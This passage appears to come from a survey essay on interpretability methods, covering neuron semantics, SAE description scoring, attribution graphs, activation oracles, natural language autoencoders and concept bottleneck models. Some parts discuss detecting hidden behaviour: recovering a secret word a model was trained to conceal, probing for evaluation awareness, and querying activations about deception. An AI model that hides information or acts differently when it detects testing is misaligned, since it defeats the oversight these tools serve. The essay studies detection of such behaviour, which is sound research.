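All three tests still depend on the texts the researchers drew their examples from. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers want interpretability to help them predict how models will behave in untried situations. The author asks whether the descriptions would remain accurate on gibberish, on attempts to make a model break its rules, on unusual tokens known to trigger odd behaviour, and on the system prompts and statements of values that developers emphasise in training. The author also suggests prompts with made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as a list of observations from a randomly generated environment where the model must predict the next one.

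The worry is reasonable, since Dorrell's result about nested latents held on ordinary web text but not on French, German or computer code. A neuron that activates only on text about the Titanic in a large web dataset could activate on something else in a prompt designed to mislead the model. The post also usefully proposes that an explanation should, at a minimum, help predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

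### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

A neuron that responds to several things may still have only one effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, therefore examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron's contribution is easier to specify than the inputs that activate it, because for a given sign of activation the neuron always pushes the residual stream in the same direction.

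To translate that direction into words, they used the J-lens, a technique introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, one makes a small change to the residual stream at some layer and records how the final layer changes in response. Averaging over many prompts and positions gives a matrix J that describes the layer's typical influence on the output. If U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, then

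token scores for a neuron = U J w

A neuron that scores highest for "tennis", "racket" and "serve" makes the model more likely to produce those words, either immediately or later in the text. The negative pole uses −w.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 promotes the output "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John. A list of the texts that activate it would make it look polysemantic, but it promotes the same word in both cases.

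Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output from one layer to another, it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also use neurons as detectors and for steering.

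The 1% figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it concerns the neuron's effect and not its activity. The "John" neuron counts as clean by this measure, although a program and an evangelist have little in common besides the word. Similarly, a latent in the image study by Grandien and colleagues linked swimming pools and billiards tables, which share the word "pool". The J-lens also describes every direction by the tokens that direction promotes, so it is more informative about neurons that help choose a word than about those that do intermediate work. In the modular addition network, a unit that follows a cosine would not correspond to any one number.

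### Superposition in the residual stream

If neurons are fairly clean, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
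- The residual stream has much more need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost a network more than it gained.
- A Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into separate parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

The second reason is easy to check for Llama 3.1 8B. Its 32 layers have 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and all of them add their output to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron stood for exactly one concept.

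InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so Cammarata's reinterpretation of its neurons cannot settle this question and is compatible with extensive superposition in transformers. Even if neurons were clean, SAEs would still be useful, because analysts often apply SAEs to the residual stream, which has no natural units to read.

A shared residual stream also makes it harder to work out which neurons influence each other. Suppose one neuron adds the vector (1, 0) and a later neuron reads along (0.6, 0.8). The connection between them has strength 0.6, the dot product of the two vectors. If the two neurons are never active on the same text, this connection does nothing, but an analyst looking only at the weights will see a strong link. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study connections of this kind that are useless or even harmful, and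 argue that they would exist even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Tigges and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by tracing connections on real inputs.

Turner and colleagues also disagree with Cammarata about the neurons. Two months before his essay, they described neurons as polysemantic, meaning that each one contributes to several features of a computation and does so differently in different contexts. The "John" neuron fits this description because it contributes to answers about software and about the Bible, but it also fits the description of a clean neuron that adds a single word.

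### What counts as one job

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron can be monosemantic or polysemantic depending on what one counts as a single concept. Several of the neurons in this debate can be classified either way. Cammarata gives the example of an idiom that exists in two languages, which an analyst could count as one thing or two, and thinks little in interpretability depends on the answer.

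| Neuron | If it has one job | If it has several |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and car | V shapes | Cat faces, car fronts, flames |
| "iy" | One spelling and its offshoots | Two letters, an abbreviation, a phrase |
| Titanic | The ship and its era | A ship, other voyages, steam engines |
| "John" | Promoting one name | A password program, a Gospel |

The choice between the columns is partly a matter of convention, but data can help decide. A broad label covers more of the neuron's activity, but also more cases in which the neuron is inactive. Suppose neuron 55 is active on 100 images, of which 60 show cat faces or car fronts and 95 contain a V shape, and is inactive on another 20 cat faces and car fronts. The label "cat face or car front" then has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 (60 out of 80), and an F1 of 0.67. If the neuron is inactive on only 10 other V shapes, the label "V shape" has an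 F1 of 0.93 and is clearly better. If it is inactive on 200, F1 drops to 0.48, and "V shape" is too broad.

Cammarata's team judged the two jobs to be "related" in about 7% of poles. This is harder to check, because people and language models are both good at finding connections. One could show judges pairs of jobs from the same pole, mixed with random pairs from different poles, without revealing which are which. If they called the random pairs related nearly as often, the category would mean little. Superposition predicts that the two kinds of pair should look alike, so the test would also help to distinguish it from recursive generalization.

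A neuron with one job may also fail to match a human concept. Most of the neurons in the modular addition network follow a single wave across the grid of number pairs, which doesn't correspond to any idea people use when they add. The neuron that began with "iy" was simplest when it responded only to those two letters, for which most readers have no concept. It came closer to a human concept when it also began responding to "do it yourself", which is also when it began to look polysemantic.

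## How analysts cope with millions of features

Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million neuron poles, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have many more latents than that. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the largest, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Spending a minute on each of the nearly 12 million others would take about 98 years of full-time work. Many studies from 2026 used SAEs with at most 131,072 latents, but one of that size for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would still give 4.2 million latents in total.

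The number of activations also grows with the length of the text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. At 200 per token, a 1,000-token answer would produce 200,000 activations to interpret in one layer.

To reduce this work, analysts have language models write the descriptions, trace only the units behind one output, search for a chosen concept, average over many tokens, or skip the units and turn whole activations into sentences. Each method introduces human concepts at some step, so a familiar concept in the result may have come from the method rather than the network.

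### Writing and scoring descriptions

A language model that describes a latent from its most active passages answers in ordinary words, so every latent gets a human concept whether or not one fits. Scoring, in which a second model predicts the latent's activity from the description alone, is meant to catch the cases where none does. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare several versions of this test, including three common ones:

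- In simulation, the model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations.
- In detection, the model decides which passages activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), researchers cut web text into 64-token fragments and rescaled each latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on five fragments where it was strongly active and five random ones.

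An invented example with a single five-word passage shows how simulation scores work. The latent's description is "tennis players".

| | Nadal | beat | Djokovic | at | Wimbledon | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | |
| Prediction from the description | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Prediction that only the middle word is active | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

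The description misses "Wimbledon" but still scores 0.86. The prediction in the last row uses neither the description nor the words, yet it scores almost as well because the strongest activation happens to be in the middle.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Neuronpedia's software cuts a 17-token passage around each strong activation, so in a sample of 500 latents from GPT-2 small, 91.3% of the passages peaked on the ninth token. Predicting activity on that token alone gave an average correlation of 0.73.

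The fuzzing tests had a similar flaw, because the number of marked tokens hinted at the answer. The software marked 3.6 tokens on average in passages where a latent was inactive, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. On 500 further latents, a rule that inferred the difference from the marks alone was also more accurate than the models, at 90.2% against 84.4%.

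Chen found no sign that the language models themselves were counting marks, and did not find that published rankings of latents are wrong. Simulation scores on passages cut at random positions averaged 0.33 with the right description and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions carry information. But a score of 0.84 means little without knowing what a rule that ignores the description would score on the same passages.

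Scores also depend on which passages the analyst draws. In tests on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the SAE design for less than 7%. The average over many latents was fairly stable, but in simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as by chance, so an analyst who picks the best-described latents for closer study is choosing partly by luck.

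Comparing a description's scores in fuzzing and detection can reveal what is wrong with it. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well in fuzzing and worse in detection. Suppose a latent is active on "court" only in texts about tennis, and its description is "the word 'court'". In fuzzing, the marked tokens in the tennis texts would fit this description, but in detection the scoring model would also pick out legal texts.

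### What a list of examples leaves out

A description based only on a latent's strongest activations is too narrow. Templeton and colleagues' best-known latent was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it was also weakly active on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. A language model shown only the top passages would describe it as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues argue, as Goodfire later did for neurons, that strong activations matter most to the model's behaviour. But weak activations would also set off a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the latent is active, so a description used for monitoring needs to cover them too.

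One remedy is to sample more widely. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) showed the describing model 40 passages, four from each of ten levels of activation. But the latent is active in all of these passages, so they can't reveal that a latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short". Feature absorption makes a latent respond less reliably when its concept is present, and Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring that reliability.

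Describing a unit's effects, such as the words it promotes or the results of steering, adds information that a list of passages can't provide. The "John" neuron was simpler to describe by its effects than by its passages, and examining effects helped expose the wrong label on the "coff" latent. Chen also mentions earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that a description can score well in simulation but miss the unit's causal role.

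AI agents can go further by running their own experiments. An agent that suspects a latent means "coffee" can write one sentence about espresso and another about a coffin, then compare the activations to see whether the latent responds to meaning or spelling. This brings automated description closer to a causal match, provided the agent tests the right alternatives. Shaham and colleagues used agents to write descriptions in 2024, and in the same year Choi and colleagues at Transluce tuned models to write and simulate them.

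### Attribution graphs and supernodes

Most features in a dictionary are irrelevant to any one output, and attribution graphs leave these out. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to study mental arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses another example from that study. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

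The features in such a graph come from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the original model's MLPs. The transcoder is a relative of the SAE, but researchers train it to predict the MLPs' output instead of rebuilding their input. In the replacement model, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection between them. Where the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, the graph contains an error term, which affects the answer but has no description.

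A full graph has far too many connections to read, so analysts remove the weak ones. Suppose the Texas feature receives a total input of 3.0, of which 1.8 comes from "Dallas", 0.6 from "state" and 0.02 from each of 30 other features. Removing every connection below 0.05 leaves only 2 of the 32 connections, but it also removes a fifth of the input.

Analysts then group the remaining features by hand. If one feature responds to the name "Texas", another to Texan cities and a third to the state's politics, an analyst may combine them in a "supernode" called "Texas". This often makes sense, because SAEs and transcoders can split one concept over several features. But the finished graph shows a single unit for Texas that exists only in the analyst's grouping. Analysts can test whether the features work together as the name implies by changing the whole group and checking the model's answer, but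 a different grouping might also pass this test.

Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers accept a replacement model because its outputs match the original's, although different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The three-neuron XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues examined are a small example. In the Dallas experiment, however, the researchers measured the effect of their edit on the original model. A replacement that misrepresented the original's computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. Šekrst and Geld therefore treat this kind of intervention as the best available standard, though one that takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

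### Searching for a chosen concept

An auditor who cares about one concept does not need a description of every latent. The simplest approach is to search the existing descriptions for a word such as "coffee", but some descriptions are wrong. This search would return the latent that is active on "coffin", because its description mistakenly mentions coffee.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) instead searches the activations of the image generator SDXL-Turbo. To find latents for horses, the method generates images of horses and of other objects, and the model SAM 3 marks the part of each image that shows the object. The method ranks latents by how much larger their share of the activity is on horses than on the other objects. It then looks for the smallest set of top-ranked latents that lets a linear classifier separate horse regions from background with 95% of the accuracy it reaches using all the latents.

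This takes about 28 trillion operations per concept. An earlier method, SAeUron, generates and scores many images to find its settings, which takes about 9,000 times as many operations. When Baker used ESSI's latents to remove a concept, an object classifier no longer recognised the concept in 68% of the images that should have shown it, and it still recognised 99% of the other objects. With the same automatic choice of strength, SAeUron's latents removed the concept in 72% of cases. With SAeUron's own slower search, its latents removed the concept in 94% of cases and ESSI's in 83%. ESSI's latents could also add a concept to an image, so they meet part of the output side of a causal match.

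This kind of search starts from a human concept, so it cannot find concepts that nobody thought to look for. SAM 3 determines what counts as a horse, and the search finds the latents that best reproduce its decisions. If no set of up to 64 latents reaches the target accuracy, the method uses the 64 highest-ranked ones, or fewer if fewer qualify. It therefore returns a result even if the dictionary has no good match, and only the removal and insertion tests show how poor the match is.

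### Averaging over a turn

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of activations instead of the number of latents. Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. If 100 latents are active for each input, an ordinary SAE produces 50,000 activations for a 500-token answer, while a turn-averaged SAE produces 100.

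One study compared ordinary SAEs with turn-averaged ones on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic. The most active turn-averaged latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

A language model then judged both sets of latents on a larger sample. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often contained specific words from the turn.

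Averaging favours concepts that persist. A property present throughout a 500-token answer keeps its full strength in the average, while one that reaches a strength of 10 on a single token adds only 0.02. A brief internal signal that the model is about to give a false answer could be lost this way. Turn-averaged latents seem to represent abstract, general concepts, but this may be partly a result of the averaging.

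### Activation oracles

An activation oracle skips the dictionary altogether. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the oracle's second layer the researchers add the activations at the placeholders:

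h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is an activation from the model under study and h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder. The formula rescales v to the length of h so that activations from different layers have a comparable effect.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

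They then tested the oracles on information that was not in the text. One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. An oracle identified the word from the models' activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess because they never learned to express uncertainty.

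A correct answer can also mislead, because the oracle may have recovered the nearby text from the activation and answered from that. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem, called text inversion, in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. If a passage mentions Wimbledon, anyone who can reconstruct it can answer "tennis" without knowing whether the model has a concept of tennis. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this by giving the describing model the original text instead of the activations. On some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing.

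To make text inversion less useful, Bauer and colleagues split models' written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score from 0.24 to 0.44 on a benchmark they built, where 0 is chance. They also recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the items.

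Vague answers are harder to filter out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of the released Qwen3 oracles in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. For example, "The model is considering how to respond" would be true of almost any activation.

When an analyst questions an oracle, the human concept often comes from the question. An oracle asked "Is the assistant being deceptive?" has to answer in terms of deception, even if the model distinguishes between situations in some other way. The oracle can also use the question to make a plausible guess.

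### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, remove the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an estimate ĥ. Training reduces

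‖h − ĥ‖²

which is also the first term of the SAE loss. The difference is that a few English sentences take the place of the active latents. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which texts that lead to a better reconstruction earn a higher reward.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and some early runs ended in garbled text. The researchers therefore give the verbaliser and the reconstructor a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Later in training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance after the warm start and 60 to 80% after full training.

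The human concepts in an NLA's text come from English and from Claude's account of what a language model attends to. Many of them apparently fit the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

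NLAs can also suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, a tool was rigged to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

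The individual claims are much less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model check claims about the input text, and found that those about broad themes were right more often than those about details. The NLA's text for a passage about Korean historical records, for example, included a source that the passage did not mention. According to the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers read the texts for repeated themes.

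Scale is a problem for NLAs too. Each activation gets a text of about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would produce half a million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the amount of text by averaging neighbouring activations before describing them. This made it harder to recover a secret word, which the texts mentioned mostly at the start of the model's turn. Averaging also made it easier to notice that a model was inventing facts, as long as the average didn't extend beyond the invented passage.

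### How fluent text can hide a mismatch

Suppose a verbaliser swaps the words "cooking" and "tennis", and the reconstructor has learned the same swap. The reconstructions are as good as before, but a person reading the texts would mistake each concept for the other. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that any consistent change in what the words stand for leaves reconstruction scores unchanged, so no such score can guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean.

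The Alignment Forum post describes an experiment that comes close to this extreme. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. For the warm start, one used normal summaries and the other used summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The normal NLA explained 70% of the variance. The other explained 68%, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, only 7.6% of the claims were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% after the warm start.

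The false texts usually quoted the last word correctly and stayed roughly on the theme, which may be enough for reconstruction. This was a small model with a small training set, and the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA produced far more plausible claims. But that NLA explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of the small NLAs, which is further evidence that better reconstruction does not always mean truer statements.

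Denamganaï also tested how useful the texts are to a reader by having a language model pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the others differed by one or two false details. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the model's performance with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect. The model scored 12% with the NLA's text for Qwen2.5-7B, about 25% with the text for Gemma-3-12B, and 92 to 100% with the conversation itself. Readers of the NLA texts were much better at telling which conversation an activation came from, so the texts can identify an activation but don't describe it accurately enough to rule out a similar but false account.

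That test concerned facts that anyone can look up in the conversation, but NLAs are most valuable for facts about the model's own processing, which are harder to check. In another experiment, Denamganaï put a hint in the prompt of a multiple-choice question, then ran the model again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA texts never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had little success with a similar test on Qwen3-8B and suggest that the information may not be in the activations. The probe result makes this explanation less likely, at least for the two models Denamganaï tested.

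Bazzani and Mossing got more favourable results when they asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, the period of a piece of prose and a blogger's age group. With almost every wording of the questions, the model did better when it read NLA texts than when it read the original writing. The NLA texts therefore conveyed information that the model had but could not normally report.

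Šekrst and Geld argue that the texts may name the wrong concept even when they respond correctly to experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises that it is being tested. The texts mentioned testing more often on test prompts than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less after Claude had made the prompts more realistic. But a state that tracked artificial wording or the format of benchmarks would have changed in the same way, so the experiments do not distinguish "the model believes it is being tested" from "the prompt looks artificial".

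A text description can also obscure a concept that has no name. For example, an NLA might well describe the cosine unit in the modular addition network as "multiples of 8", which could help the reconstructor but mislead the reader. An SAE would at least leave an unexplained latent for someone to investigate.

### Who checks the model that writes the labels

Each shortcut discards something and takes its human concepts from a different place.

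| Method | What it discards | Where the human concepts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Automated description | Passages outside the sample, often the weak activations | The model that writes the description |
| Attribution graph | Weak connections, and any detail within a supernode | The names of features and supernodes |
| Concept search | Everything unrelated to the chosen concept | The concept and the labelled examples |
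| Averaging | Brief activity and its position in the text | The descriptions of the averaged latents |
| Activation oracle | Whatever nobody asks about | The questions and the training answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | What the text does not convey, 20 to 40% of the variance in Anthropic's NLAs | English, and the summaries for the warm start |

Analysts usually use a language model to check the labels that a language model wrote. In most of van der Ben and colleagues' tests, Gemini Flash both wrote the descriptions and scored them. If the scoring model interprets a vague description the same way as the model that wrote it, the score will be high even if a person would read it differently.

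A language model acting as a judge can also change the labels. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded their NLA for claims that the judge considered true. This made the checkable claims clearly more accurate when they used the reward briefly at the end of training. When they used it from the beginning, the texts became vague and full of hedges, which made them harder to prove wrong. The judge could only compare claims with the input text, so it could not correct claims about what the model was thinking.

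People check the automated graders on a small scale. Two of the researchers who studied evaluation awareness graded 186 NLA texts by hand and agreed with their automated grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader's judgments of the texts are close to a person's, but not that the texts are true of the activations. Testing that takes evidence from outside the chain of language models, such as an edit that changes the output as predicted or the faulty training data behind the Russian answers.

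Analysts can also check a random sample of labels by hand. With 400 labels, they can estimate the share of wrong ones to within about five percentage points, whether the dictionary has 10,000 latents or 12 million. But if 10% of 12 million labels are wrong, they will not know from the sample which 1.2 million those are. An auditor who relies on one latent, such as one for deception, still has to test it directly.

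## Methods that tie features to named human concepts

The methods described so far start from a network's units and look for human concepts that fit them. Researchers can also start from a list of concepts, collect labelled examples of each, and then either test whether a network is sensitive to the concepts or train units to represent them. Units trained this way have names from the start, so nobody has to guess afterwards what they mean. The names can still be wrong, because a unit may also carry information other than its concept.

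### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers. To find a direction for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, records the activations f(x) they produce in one layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the striped side and has length one. In some experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

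The analyst then measures how the network's output depends on this direction. If h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations, its sensitivity to stripes on an image x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the score rises with each coordinate of the activation. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = ∇h · v = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

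Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In their tests, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. But the score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept whose effect is tiny but always positive scores 1.

The vector also depends on what the example photographs happen to share. When the researchers built a vector from photographs of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The vector apparently represented suits and ties rather than the concept of running a company.

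### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, force a network to base its predictions on listed concepts, whereas a concept activation vector leaves the network unchanged. The model has the form f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from the input x and f predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, g estimates ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f uses them to grade the arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that value and get a new grade.

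The two parts can learn separately, with f trained on the true concept labels, or in sequence, with f trained on the predictions of g. They can also learn jointly, by minimising

Loss: L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here y is the right answer, cⱼ is the label for concept j, and λ sets how much weight the concepts get. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect, so this is an ordinary network with concept names assigned to one of its layers.

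| Model | Error in x-ray grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, separate training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck therefore did not make predictions worse on x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by between two and seven percentage points. It also predicted 112 bird attributes with an error of about 3%, while linear probes on the ordinary network had an error of 9%. So the attributes birdwatchers use were harder to read from a network that had learned the species without them.

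The bird labels describe species rather than individual birds, which affects what the slots mean. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. If most crows had black wings, for example, every crow was labelled as having them. A slot trained on these labels learns something closer to "belongs to a species that usually has black wings", and its output would be marked wrong if it correctly indicated that a white-winged crow lacked black wings.

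*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes between correcting the concept such a model predicts, as the radiologist does, and editing the input so that the concept appears or disappears. The first intervention corresponds to the output side of a causal match, and the second to the input side. A bottleneck guarantees only that its slots affect the answer, so they may still respond to the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concept predictions depended on parts of the input that did not correspond to anything meaningful.

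### Leakage

A concept slot leaks if it carries information that its label does not. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to estimate the probability that a digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two probabilities. Both true labels were "no" for every remaining digit, so they contained no information about whether it was odd or even. Accuracy should therefore have been 50%, but it was 69%.

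This happens because a probability also reflects how close an image comes to being a 4. A 9 might get 0.02 and a 0 might get 0.0001, and the second network can use the difference. The first network learned its concepts without being trained on the odd-or-even task, so joint training is not the only cause of leakage. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no removes much of this information but not all, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe the images fairly well.

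*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible accuracy from the true concept labels:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

For the digits, Λ is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. A value of zero does not rule out leakage, because a model can use leaked information and still fall short of the best possible accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the more general point that training requires each slot to predict its concept but does not limit what else the slot may encode.

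An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined three independent yes-or-no properties and set the task of predicting whether at least two were true. The bottleneck had slots for only two of the properties. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, because its two slots also carried information about the third property. Adding an unnamed third slot did not solve the problem, because that slot did not reliably pick up the missing property and sometimes contained information about the other two.

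*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. If a list of animal traits omits "scales", a model cannot recognise reptiles accurately from the listed traits alone. Eliminating leakage would therefore reduce accuracy, and the explanation of reptiles would still be incomplete. The paper proposes training the model to give the right answer when a person has set all the concepts, so that corrections still work in a model that leaks.

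This is a good argument if the goal is accurate predictions that people can correct, but it is less helpful for learning what a slot represents. If the exact strength of the "four-legged" slot also reveals whether an animal has scales, the name describes only part of what the slot does. The label "short" was incomplete in the same way, because its latent also carried "starts with S".

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes versions that avoid collecting human labels. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP's score for the similarity between an image and each concept's name replaces the human label. Because the final classifier uses these continuous scores, it can exploit leaked information, as could the network that sorted odd digits from even ones.

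### AlignSAE

A bottleneck model needs its own training, which is impractical for an existing language model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, keep the model fixed and add the named concepts to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on its activations. The dictionary has one latent, called a slot, for each listed concept and a much larger bank of free latents for everything else. The loss extends the usual one:

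Loss: λ₁‖h − ĥ‖² + λ₂ Σ zᵢ + λ₃ L_align + λ₄ L_separate + λ₅ L_answer

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The others work as follows:

- L_align makes the correct slot the most active one. It converts the slots' activations into probabilities that add up to 1 and penalises a low probability for the labelled concept. With six slots at 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a probability of 75%. If that is the right slot, the penalty is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29.
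- L_separate penalises correlation between the slots and the free latents, to keep the bank from duplicating the named concepts.
- L_answer requires a small additional network to predict the first token of the model's answer from the slots alone.

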